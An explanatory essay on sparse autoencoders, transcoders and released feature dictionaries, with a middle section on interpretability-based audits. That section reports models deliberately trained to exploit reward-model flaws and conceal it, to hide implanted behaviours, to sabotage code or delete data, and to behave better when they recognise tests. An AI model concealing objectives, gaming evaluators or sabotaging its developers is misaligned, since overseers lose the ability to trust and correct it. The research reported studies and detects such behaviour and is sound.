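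A ReLU with a bias of −0.5 turns 0.3 into 0 and 2 into 1.5. In a JumpReLU, each feature has its own learned threshold. If that threshold is 0.5, the JumpReLU also turns 0.3 into 0 but leaves 2 unchanged.

The loss counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

In the earlier example with the activation (2, 0), the L1 penalty lowered the best strength from 2 to 1.95. With the new loss, the best strength is 2, because a lower strength doesn't reduce the count. The count also distinguishes the two perfect reconstructions in that example. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for 2d₁ and 0.3 for 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃.

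The count of active features has no useful gradient, so the team substituted an approximate one that depends on the values of z in a small window around the threshold. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gemma Scope* that too wide a window gives sparse features but worse reconstruction, while too narrow a window keeps the thresholds from training, so the features aren't sparse. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations at least as well as Gated and TopK autoencoders with the same number of active features.

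### Letting the number of active features vary

TopK, the rule that OpenAI's researchers used on GPT-4, keeps the same number of features, k, for every token, although some tokens probably need more than others. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda let the number vary between tokens by keeping the n × k largest feature strengths across a batch of n activations.

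Suppose k is 2, and the encoder computes strengths of 5, 4, 3 and 0.2 for one token and 2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 for another. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 0.4 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, so the first token gets three features and the second gets one.

Selecting features across a whole batch creates a problem when researchers use the autoencoder, because a token's features would depend on which other texts were in the batch. After training, the autoencoder therefore uses a fixed threshold, the average of the smallest feature strength kept in each batch. This makes it a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold for all features.

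On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at every k tested. It also reconstructed them better than JumpReLU. But when the reconstruction replaced the real activation, the model predicted text better with BatchTopK than with JumpReLU only at k = 16.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar solution in a different way in *Llama Scope*. They trained with TopK and then replaced it with a threshold that lets k features fire on average, an idea they credit to Anthropic's research notes of August 2024.

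### Nested dictionaries

Penalizing the number of active features fixes shrinkage, but it doesn't stop an autoencoder from learning combined features that the model may not have. In the earlier example of "the" in a physics text, the L1 penalty was 2 for two separate features and 1.41 for a single combined feature. If the penalty counts features instead, it is 2 for the separate features and 1 for the combined one, so the combined feature has an even larger advantage.

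*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, by Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima, Adam Karvonen and Nanda, addresses this with dictionaries nested like Russian dolls. The authors choose a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m, where m is the full dictionary, and require the first features up to each size to reconstruct the activation without the rest:

loss = Σᵢ ‖x − (b + f₁d₁ + … + fₘᵢdₘᵢ)‖²

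The sum runs over the chosen sizes, and a sparsity rule applies as before. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that the sizes can either stay fixed or change at random from batch to batch.

Suppose the smallest dictionary has two features and must represent "the", physics, and both together. One feature for "the" and one for physics can do this perfectly. A feature for the combination would reconstruct "the" alone badly. The general features therefore tend to come first, and later features add detail.

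The nested design aims to reduce feature absorption, according to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). Absorption happens when a narrow feature takes over some of a broad feature's cases, so the broad feature no longer covers them. The Arabic-script feature in Anthropic's one-layer model seems to have had such a gap at the prefix "al-". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* this way, but they still list how far nesting solves the related problem of feature splitting as an open question.

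### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes what a model represents at one point in the network, not how the model computed it. A feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own activation function, so an earlier feature's effect on it depends on everything else in the text. The Pythia team had run into this problem when it tried to link features across an MLP layer without running any text through the model.

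A transcoder replaces the MLP layer with a wider one in which few units are active. It takes the layer's input x and predicts the layer's output:

MLP(x) ≈ D ReLU(Ex + c) + b

A transcoder's formula is almost the same as a sparse autoencoder's, but a transcoder is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, while an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its own input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They found the transcoders at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

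With transcoders, researchers can read connections between features from the weights. If an earlier feature has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, and a later feature has the encoder row eⱼ, the earlier feature's direct contribution to the later one is

fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only fᵢ depends on the text. If dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 1 to the later one's input when it fires at a strength of 2, and 2 when it fires at 4. This calculation covers only the direct path and assumes that the attention pattern stays fixed. The three researchers used it to study how GPT-2 small completes a range of years with an end year later than the start year.

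Anthropic later extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders, in which one set of features reconstructs the outputs of MLP layers throughout the model. They suit concepts that a model spreads over several layers, but they take a lot of compute because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Like Anthropic, they found that cross-layer transcoders could explain a prediction with fewer features than single-layer ones.

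### Who made the improvements?

Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind in this period, co-wrote the papers on Gated, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders and on transcoders. His co-authors on the transcoders paper were at Yale and Columbia. Staff at an AI developer therefore took part in all five improvements, but anyone could download the models they needed.

Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, two of the Conjecture report's three authors, made another improvement in 2024. With two colleagues, they developed the output-preserving training that the Pythia paper had suggested. Their method trains the autoencoder to reduce how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the activation. McDougall and colleagues used it for a short final stage of training on a few of their dictionaries.

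Most of these changes make an autoencoder more accurate for a given number of active features, but they don't clearly make the features easier to interpret. In a small blind study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, experts couldn't establish whether Gated or ordinary features were more interpretable. Zhengfu He and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 768 features from Llama 3.1 8B, half from TopK autoencoders and half from the 2023 design, and found no significant difference. In a smaller check by hand, about 10% of the features made no sense. Both checks used only the text that activated each feature most strongly, so they could have missed an improvement in weak activations.

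But accuracy improved substantially. In the same project, TopK needed about 50 active features where the older design needed about 150, and its reconstruction was as good or better. Replacing the residual stream near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B with a reconstruction from one of the larger dictionaries raised the loss by 0.16, compared with about 0.47 for Pythia-70M in 2023. The models and layers differ, so the better design explains only part of the change.

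By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, though it continued to publish trained dictionaries for others to use.

### Released dictionaries

Google DeepMind published the first large collection, Gemma Scope, in August 2024. It has more than 400 autoencoders, not counting versions that differ only in sparsity, and over 30 million features in total, close to the number in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. That dictionary covers only one layer, while Gemma Scope covers every layer of two models, so researchers can use it to follow a computation from layer to layer.

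Llama Scope came two months later and was the first large collection in the table below to come from a university. Researchers at Fudan University and two research institutes in Shanghai built it for a model that Meta had published. The start-up Goodfire then moved to much larger models. Its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. One contributor to the R1 project was an independent researcher visiting the company.

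Google DeepMind followed Gemma Scope with Gemma Scope 2, and in May 2026 the Qwen team at Alibaba also published dictionaries for its own open models, in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). An individual user trained the newest release in the table, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, on computer code.

In the table, B means billion parameters and K means 1,024 features.

| Date | Maker | Model | Dictionaries |
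|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Every layer, 16K to 128K features; three layers of each with 1 million |
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 27B | Three layers, 128K features |
| October 2024 | Fudan University and partners | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer, 32K or 128K features |
| By January 2025 | Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B | One layer |
| By April 2025 | Goodfire | DeepSeek R1 (671B) | One layer: one dictionary for general reasoning, one for mathematics |
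| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27B | Every layer, 16K or 256K features; four layers of each with up to 1 million |
| May 2026 | Qwen team | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Every layer, 32K to 128K features |
| By September 2026 | Individual user | Qwen3.8 27B | Every layer, 40K features |

EleutherAI contributed software. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites its open-source tool for describing features automatically, from July 2024.

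The developers could train dictionaries on text that outsiders don't have. Google DeepMind used text from the same distribution as Gemma's training data, and the Qwen team used in-house data. Zhengfu He and colleagues used SlimPajama, a public collection. They trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, and the reconstruction error was 12% higher near the end of 8,192-token texts. Most of their dictionaries, though trained on the base Llama model, also worked on the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. Public text therefore seems good enough to train a useful dictionary, though none of these projects compared it directly with a developer's own data.

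The Qwen team also used features while developing models. When a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into an answer to an English prompt, the team ranked the active features by strength and found one for Chinese near the top. Suppressing it removed the Chinese text. In further training, the team penalised such features so that the model would switch languages less often.

Some published dictionaries are incomplete. Goodfire removed dead features from its dictionaries, along with features it considered harmful, many of which represented graphic descriptions of crimes. The removed features made up about 30% of the dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% of the one for Llama 3.3 70B. A researcher who wants to study how a model represents crime would have to train a new dictionary.

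### What did the dictionaries cost?

Lieberum and colleagues report using more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, or at least 6 × 10²² operations. At the speed and rental price assumed earlier, that many operations would take one data-centre GPU about 19 years and cost about $330,000. The 90 dictionaries in Anthropic's 2023 paper would have cost at most $3,300 under the same assumptions.

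Most of this computation comes from the number of dictionaries. For a dictionary with 128K features, one training step on 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips. Training on 8 billion activations takes nearly 2 million steps, or about 24 hours.

Storage was another large cost. Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations because keeping them for a few months was far cheaper than recomputing them for each new dictionary. For Gemma Scope 2, it stored about 110 petabytes and trained more than a trillion autoencoder parameters, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*.

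A university can't easily store all the activations needed to train an autoencoder. For Llama 3.1 8B, the activation for one token takes up 4,096 times as much space as the token itself. Zhengfu He and colleagues therefore computed activations only when they needed them, much as Nanda had. They had to run Llama again for each new dictionary size, but a single A100 card is enough to train an autoencoder for an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

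Individuals can do smaller projects on a gaming card. Kroonen AI's *Mapping the Mind of Qwen 3.5 9B* describes a dictionary with 16,384 features for one layer. Collecting the activations and training the dictionary took about four hours on an RTX 4090. The training used the same L1 penalty as the 2023 work and about 50 million tokens, as many as the Pythia team's largest runs, but on a model about 20 times the size of Pythia-410M. A dictionary trained on so little text will miss most rare concepts. The figures for this project are Kroonen AI's own.

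### How close are the open models to production models?

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their production models, so outsiders can't compare parameter counts directly. In mid-2024, when the two companies reported autoencoder results on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, the open models with dictionaries were clearly less capable. Google DeepMind's published work on autoencoders had by then reached Gemma-7B. Gemma Scope extended this to a 27-billion-parameter model that August, but covered only three of its layers.

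DeepSeek R1 considerably narrowed the gap between open models and the strongest production models. It was among the strongest reasoning models when DeepSeek released it in January 2025, and DeepSeek offered it to users in its own app. Because its weights were open, Goodfire could train autoencoders on it within about three months without DeepSeek's help.

But few outsiders could repeat that work. At one byte per parameter, R1's weights take up 671 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte data-centre cards can hold. Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* acknowledges that most independent researchers would find R1 difficult to run, and the company published the text that activates each feature most strongly so that they could still study the features. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers similar help with Llama 3.3 70B, which it described as its biggest model yet. Users can send their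 own text and get back the activations without running the model themselves.

Open models have since grown much faster than the models with public dictionaries. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K2 with one trillion parameters in July 2025 (AIwire, *China’s Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2*, 2025). A year later it published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026). The Beijing government describes K3 as close to the leading closed models (*Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, 2026), though it has an interest in promoting a local company.

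The table lists no dictionaries for Kimi models. Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as R1 and 80 times as many as the largest model in Qwen-Scope. The largest models with dictionaries for every layer still have only about 30 billion parameters, so outsiders who want to trace a computation through a whole model have to use one far smaller than the best open models.

Compute alone doesn't explain why the Kimi models lack public dictionaries. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, and running a model takes about two operations per parameter used. Processing 8 billion tokens, as many as Google DeepMind used for most of its dictionaries, would take

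2 × 32 billion × 8 billion ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ operations

At the speed and rental price assumed earlier, this would cost about $2,800. At a fifth of that speed, which is roughly what Nanda achieved in his replication, it would cost about $14,000. Training the dictionary would cost extra. The harder part is keeping a trillion parameters in memory, which takes at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and having engineers who can run a model across all of them.

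## Which later findings about features needed a production model?

By 2025, researchers were using features to find out why a model behaves badly. Developers ran three such projects on their own production models. Anthropic staged a search for a hidden goal, OpenAI looked for harmful "personas" in GPT-4o, and Anthropic inspected Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Each project has a counterpart on open models, so we can repeat the 2023 comparison.

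Researchers can test some of the claims on any sufficiently capable model, because they concern language models in general. One example is the claim that training on bad advice strengthens features for villainous characters. Other claims concern a single product, such as how much of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends on recognising tests, and researchers can't check those by looking inside a different model.

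### A hidden objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second network that scores answers by imitating human judgments. If the reward model has flaws, the chatbot may learn to exploit them. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) described an experiment in which one team deliberately created this problem and others had to find it.

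The first team invented 52 flaws. One was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. The team then changed Claude 3.5 Haiku in three ways:

1. It trained the model on invented documents that presented all 52 flaws as real.
2. It trained the model to exploit 47 of them.
3. It trained the model never to admit why it behaved this way.

The finished model also exploited the other five flaws. Their only connection to the 47 was the claim that reward models had them, so the model had evidently learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

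Four teams of auditors, who knew none of this, then investigated the model. After some open-ended work, Anthropic showed them one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Three teams answered correctly. The fourth did not, and it was the only team without access to the training data, which included the documents listing the flaws. Four teams are too few to measure the value of each kind of access, and a real model's training data may contain no such documents.

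On the fastest team, one researcher used a sparse autoencoder to find the invented documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active features until finding one that also fired on the documents. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text with a similar meaning to that sentence worked equally well. The sentence and the documents were both about unintended behaviour in AI systems. The result was therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that features could reveal what a model was hiding.

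Features were more useful when the auditor started from the behaviour. Searching the training data with the text of a chocolate omelette recipe returns only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote such a recipe included some for flaws in reward models. Switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. Even so, Anthropic concluded that the work didn't establish whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

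### The same experiment on Llama

In December 2025, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the altered model from Llama 3.3 70B and published it with its training data. They were not outsiders, since the work appeared on Anthropic's alignment blog and Sam Marks, the lead author of the original paper, was a co-author. But anyone with enough computing power can now repeat the work.

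The Llama model also exploited flaws that the team had left out of the second stage of training. Auditors can sometimes get around a chatbot's training by having the model write the user's side of a conversation or continue a text about the assistant. Haiku revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% of attempts with the first method and 11.4% with the second, while Llama did so in almost none.

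The evidence that Llama had a general objective was weaker in one respect. The researchers put news articles in the prompt, one of which described a new preference and attributed it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. Llama followed the preference only slightly more often when it was attributed to a reward model. In Haiku, this difference had grown by 11 percentage points over training.

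For the original game, Anthropic had trained its autoencoder on the invented documents as well as ordinary text. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used Goodfire's public dictionary, which predated the altered model. They added up each feature's activation at the start of the assistant's turn across their training prompts and examined the top 20. One fired on the invented documents and also where the model was exploiting a flaw, for example by adding needless decimal places, recommending a film or giving a country's population in brackets.

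This feature had a less obvious meaning in ordinary Llama, where it fired mainly on chemistry terms and other technical text, and sometimes on text about machine learning. An auditor who relied on a label from the original model could easily have overlooked it. The researchers didn't have teams audit the Llama model, so they couldn't say whether the feature would have led anyone to the hidden objective.

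A larger test of auditing tools followed in March 2026. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. They combined two ways of implanting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. An AI agent took the place of the human auditors. It audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools:

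56 models × 16 runs × 13 sets of tools = 11,648 audits

The agent could submit up to ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any of them was right. The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. Its success rate was highest, at over 50%, with tools that had another model write many varied prompts. These tools need no access to activations.

Sparse autoencoders gave only limited help overall, but they made a clear difference with some of the models that opposed AI regulation. The agent failed every time to identify these models' behaviour through conversation alone. When it saw which features were most active across 50 generic prompts, they included clusters about AI governance and regulation, and the agent then guessed the behaviour and tested its guess. More often, it had trouble picking out the relevant features from a long list. A person might have used the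 same features better, so the result partly reflects the agent's limits.

AuditBench provides much stronger evidence than four human teams could about how useful features are in an audit, and it didn't require Claude's weights. Other researchers can also test new tools on its models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes one that subtracts the original model's weights from the altered model's and keeps only the main direction of the change. This tool needs both sets of weights but no sparse autoencoder.

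### Personas in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure computer code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June 2025) showed that training on bad advice about a single subject has the same effect. A version of GPT-4o trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

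The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, looked for the cause as follows:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using some of the text from the model's original training.
2. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features and selected the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
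4. They read the text that activated those ten features.

The strongest feature fired on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that give a model a role to play to try to get around its safety training. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

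Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more likely. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, and that behavior then appears in unrelated conversations. The steering results fit this explanation, but they don't show how a character is selected or how the features interact.

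The toxic persona feature could also be used to detect a problem before it showed in the model's answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad examples. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature was already noticeably more active when 5% of the data was bad.

In another experiment, a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests gave no misaligned answers to the 44 prompts, although it was more deceptive in other tests. The toxic persona feature was also more active in this model after training. Wang and colleagues had chosen the feature because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, which an auditor facing an unfamiliar problem wouldn't know. When the researchers ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and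 three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but picking them out would have taken more work.

### Personas in open models

In May 2025, Andy Arditi and a colleague named Chen were looking for "misaligned persona" features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, working under Jack Lindsey in Anthropic's fellowship programme. According to *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), they stopped when they learned of OpenAI's similar work. This fits Merton's account of multiple discovery. They still published their initial results and dictionaries, and anyone can browse the features on Neuronpedia.

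Wang and colleagues describe two other projects on open models from around the same time. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A model with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers remained coherent. Soligo and colleagues found a direction for misalignment by comparing average activations on misaligned and aligned answers, a method much like the simpler one that Anthropic had tried on Claude 3 Sonnet. Adding the direction to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them less misaligned.

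Researchers could therefore produce the effect and control it with a single direction without GPT-4o or a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder helped explain what the direction might consist of. Soligo and colleagues also found directions for particular kinds of misalignment, but they had to choose examples of each kind in advance. Researchers using OpenAI's dictionary found signs that sarcasm was an important part of the problem without having to look for it specifically.

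The closest reproduction of OpenAI's analysis came from the University of Bonn in August 2026. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used only open models and public dictionaries. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and another on good advice about the same subject. For each feature they then computed

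shift = average activation after harmful advice − average activation after good advice

Subtracting the second average removes changes that come from the subject alone. If a feature for medical terms averages 0.9 in both copies, its shift is 0. If a feature for sarcasm averages 0.5 after harmful advice and 0.1 after good advice, its shift is 0.4.

Each misalignment rate in the table comes from 240 answers, 30 to each of eight questions. The good advice never raised the rate above 0.5%.

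| Model | Maker of the dictionary | Features | Misaligned answers after harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arditi and Chen | 131,000 | 23–27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arditi and Chen | 131,000 | 21–27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google DeepMind | 131,000 | 17–28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google DeepMind | 262,000 | 25–35% |

In all four models, fine-tuning on harmful advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass safety training. It weakened features for refusing requests and for the model's identity as an assistant. Vetter and colleagues steered each model with about 30 promising features, and one in five of these made a normal model misaligned. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, resembled GPT-4o's toxic persona and produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. Steering could also reduce the share of misaligned answers from a misaligned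 model to about 1%.

To check that the meaning of the features mattered, the team steered with 50 features per model, chosen at random from those that had shifted strongly. In the three models with reported averages, steering with the random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time, compared with 2% to 5% for the features selected for their meaning. The size of a feature's shift didn't predict how well it worked for steering, so comparing activations before and after training gives only a list of candidates. Three of the four effective Llama features also appeared in Arditi and Chen's results, although the two teams selected features differently.

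The Bonn team then went beyond OpenAI's analysis by searching a million web documents for text that activated the effective features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The format or machine-written style of the text must therefore have mattered as well as its subject.

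The developers of the four models hadn't published their training text, so the team searched a public collection instead. A developer can search the text its model learned from. Outsiders also can't monitor the toxic persona feature during OpenAI's own training runs, where an early warning would be most useful. The general account of emergent misalignment doesn't depend on access to the training text or those runs, and evidence from open models now supports it well.

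### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave better because it recognised tests?

In tests before its release in 2025, Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked artificial. If the model behaves well partly because it notices this, the test results could make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. It might also recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading its answers isn't enough to tell whether this recognition affects its behaviour.

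Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report published with the model, describes how researchers looked for signs of this inside the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot of the model saved partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They then compared an early snapshot with the finished model to see which features had become more active.

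On scenarios designed to tempt the model to misbehave, some of the largest increases were in features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and writing about AI safety. Features barely changed on ordinary documents. In one set of scenarios, the researchers measured activations only on the prompt, before the model had written anything, so those activations couldn't simply have been responses to the model's own remarks about being tested.

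Next they steered Sonnet 4.5 away from these four features, six related ones and four simpler directions. Each simpler direction came from a pair of prompts, such as "The following is a real scenario" and its fictional counterpart.

The main test used 100 scenarios. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Steering with any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Some directions also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random features at the same strength caused no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour didn't come from disturbing the model in just any direction.

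Anthropic notes that even the worst result was no higher than the roughly 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. With 100 scenarios, a difference of two or three cases could easily be chance. A second set, of 50 scenarios, gives better evidence of a real improvement, because steering raised misbehaviour from zero to only a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In a third set, about financial crimes, the model never misbehaved even with steering.

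Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour but not all of it. It found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. Recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. Steering might also have impaired its reasoning, since in one scenario the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Without steering, the four features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which responses would be misaligned, so they explain little of the variation in normal behaviour.

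The simpler directions also worked. In longer, multi-turn tests, the direction for fictional scenarios and the feature for fake or suspicious content had some of the strongest effects. The steering experiment therefore didn't depend entirely on a sparse autoencoder, though researchers had first used one to find which concepts grew more active during training.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes similar experiments on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The experiments start with a linear probe, a weighted sum of an activation's entries that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversation. They then steer the models towards or away from the probe's direction, and GPT-5.4 judges how clearly the models say that they are being tested.

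Such experiments can show whether open models change their behaviour when they recognise a test, as Anthropic suspects many models do, but not how much this affected Sonnet 4.5. Measuring that requires access to Sonnet 4.5 itself. The comparison over training also requires early snapshots, which developers may keep private even if they publish the final weights. Of the three pairs, this is the clearest case of a finding that only the developer could establish.

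### Sparse autoencoders at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic still used sparse autoencoders to inspect its strongest models in 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes one trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through a post-training snapshot of the model. The autoencoder's features include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

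For Mythos Preview, researchers used gradient attribution to find the features that mattered most for an output. This method estimates a feature's effect by multiplying its strength by the rate at which the output changes as that strength increases. If a feature has a strength of 2 and each unit adds 0.3 to a token's logit, its estimated contribution is 0.6. Unlike ranking by activation, the method can find weakly active features that matter, as some did in Claude 3 Sonnet. It also takes much less computation than removing thousands of features one at a time. But the estimate can be wrong, because the effect of a small change may not predict the effect of a large one.

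Sparse autoencoders also compete with newer tools. In AuditBench, the most useful tool that read activations was the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Steering came next, ahead of sparse autoencoders. In one group of 14 models, each with a different hidden behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the oracle improved on ordinary conversation for eight. For the model in this group that opposed AI regulation, the agent's success rate rose from 0% to 88%. However, the oracle's answers were sometimes too general to help.

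In 2026, Anthropic ran another blind auditing game to test whether its auditing process as a whole would catch models trained to sabotage the company's work. It trained three versions of an unpublished internal model to do things like delete data or make harmful changes to code, generally only when Anthropic's own staff were using them. Outsiders can build models with hidden behaviours like this from open models, but they can't use them to measure how well Anthropic's internal audits work on Claude.

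## Does agreement between the groups show that the features are real?

In 2023, the Pythia team and Anthropic both found features for German text and for capitalised titles, although they studied different models. This agreement suggests that language models contain such features, but it could also have come from the method or the text, because both groups used sparse autoencoders and both sets of models were trained on the Pile. German text, for example, differs from English in nearly every word, so an autoencoder might pick it out in the activations of almost any network.

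The answer also depends on what "real" means. It could mean that a feature corresponds to something the model computes and uses, or, more strongly, that the model has one definite set of features and autoencoders find it. The plan by Elhage and colleagues to list all of a model's features depended on the stronger claim. There is good evidence for the weaker claim, at least for many individual features, but a good deal of evidence against the stronger one.

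### Matches between models

Bricken and colleagues noticed that their features for German and for title case resembled those that Logan Riggs Smith had described in Pythia-70M. Other features in the 2023 dictionaries matched single neurons in one-layer models that Anthropic had earlier trained with SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret. Those neurons responded to base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals. They were found without an autoencoder, so the use of autoencoders can't fully explain the matches.

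Such comparisons are informal, and among thousands of features a few will resemble something in the literature by chance. Anthropic's team also made a quantitative comparison between two copies of its one-layer model that had started from different random weights. The team trained a dictionary on each copy, then matched each feature in one dictionary to the feature in the other whose activations on the same text correlated best with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when the team matched the two models' neurons in the same way. Each feature had eight times as many candidates as each neuron, which helps the features somewhat, but chance matches among a few thousand candidates would rarely come near 0.72.

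The features for Arabic, DNA, Hebrew and base64 all had close matches, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. Their effects on the output seemed to agree less well. For the Arabic feature, the effects on all possible next tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. In another pair of features, the activations had a correlation of 0.98, but the effects were negatively correlated. Both features fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and predict the full stop that follows it. The full stop was the only token that both features made much more likely. Their small effects on thousands of other tokens were probably noise, which the model can tolerate because those tokens are very unlikely anyway.

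The team therefore multiplied each feature's activation by its effect on the actual next token. By this measure, features that fired on the same text usually also helped predict the same tokens.

The "pone" feature fires on 0.02% of tokens only because the Pile contains so many scientific papers. A model trained on other text might not have this feature. When features match between two copies of one architecture trained on identical data, Bricken and colleagues call this the most minimal kind of universality one could hope for.

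### Models with random weights

If the text alone explains the agreement, an autoencoder should find similar features in a model that has learned nothing. Anthropic tested this by shuffling a model's weights. Many of the shuffled model's features each fired on one token, so its features had a higher median automated score than the trained model's.

Bricken and colleagues separated out these single-token features, whose strongest activation was on the same token in all 20 top examples. Among the remaining features, those from the real model scored higher than those from the shuffled model, which did about as well as polysemantic neurons. The human rater also preferred the real model's features.

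Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol later ran a similar test on much larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the average and spread of each original weight matrix. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. They also used the Pythia weights from before training began.

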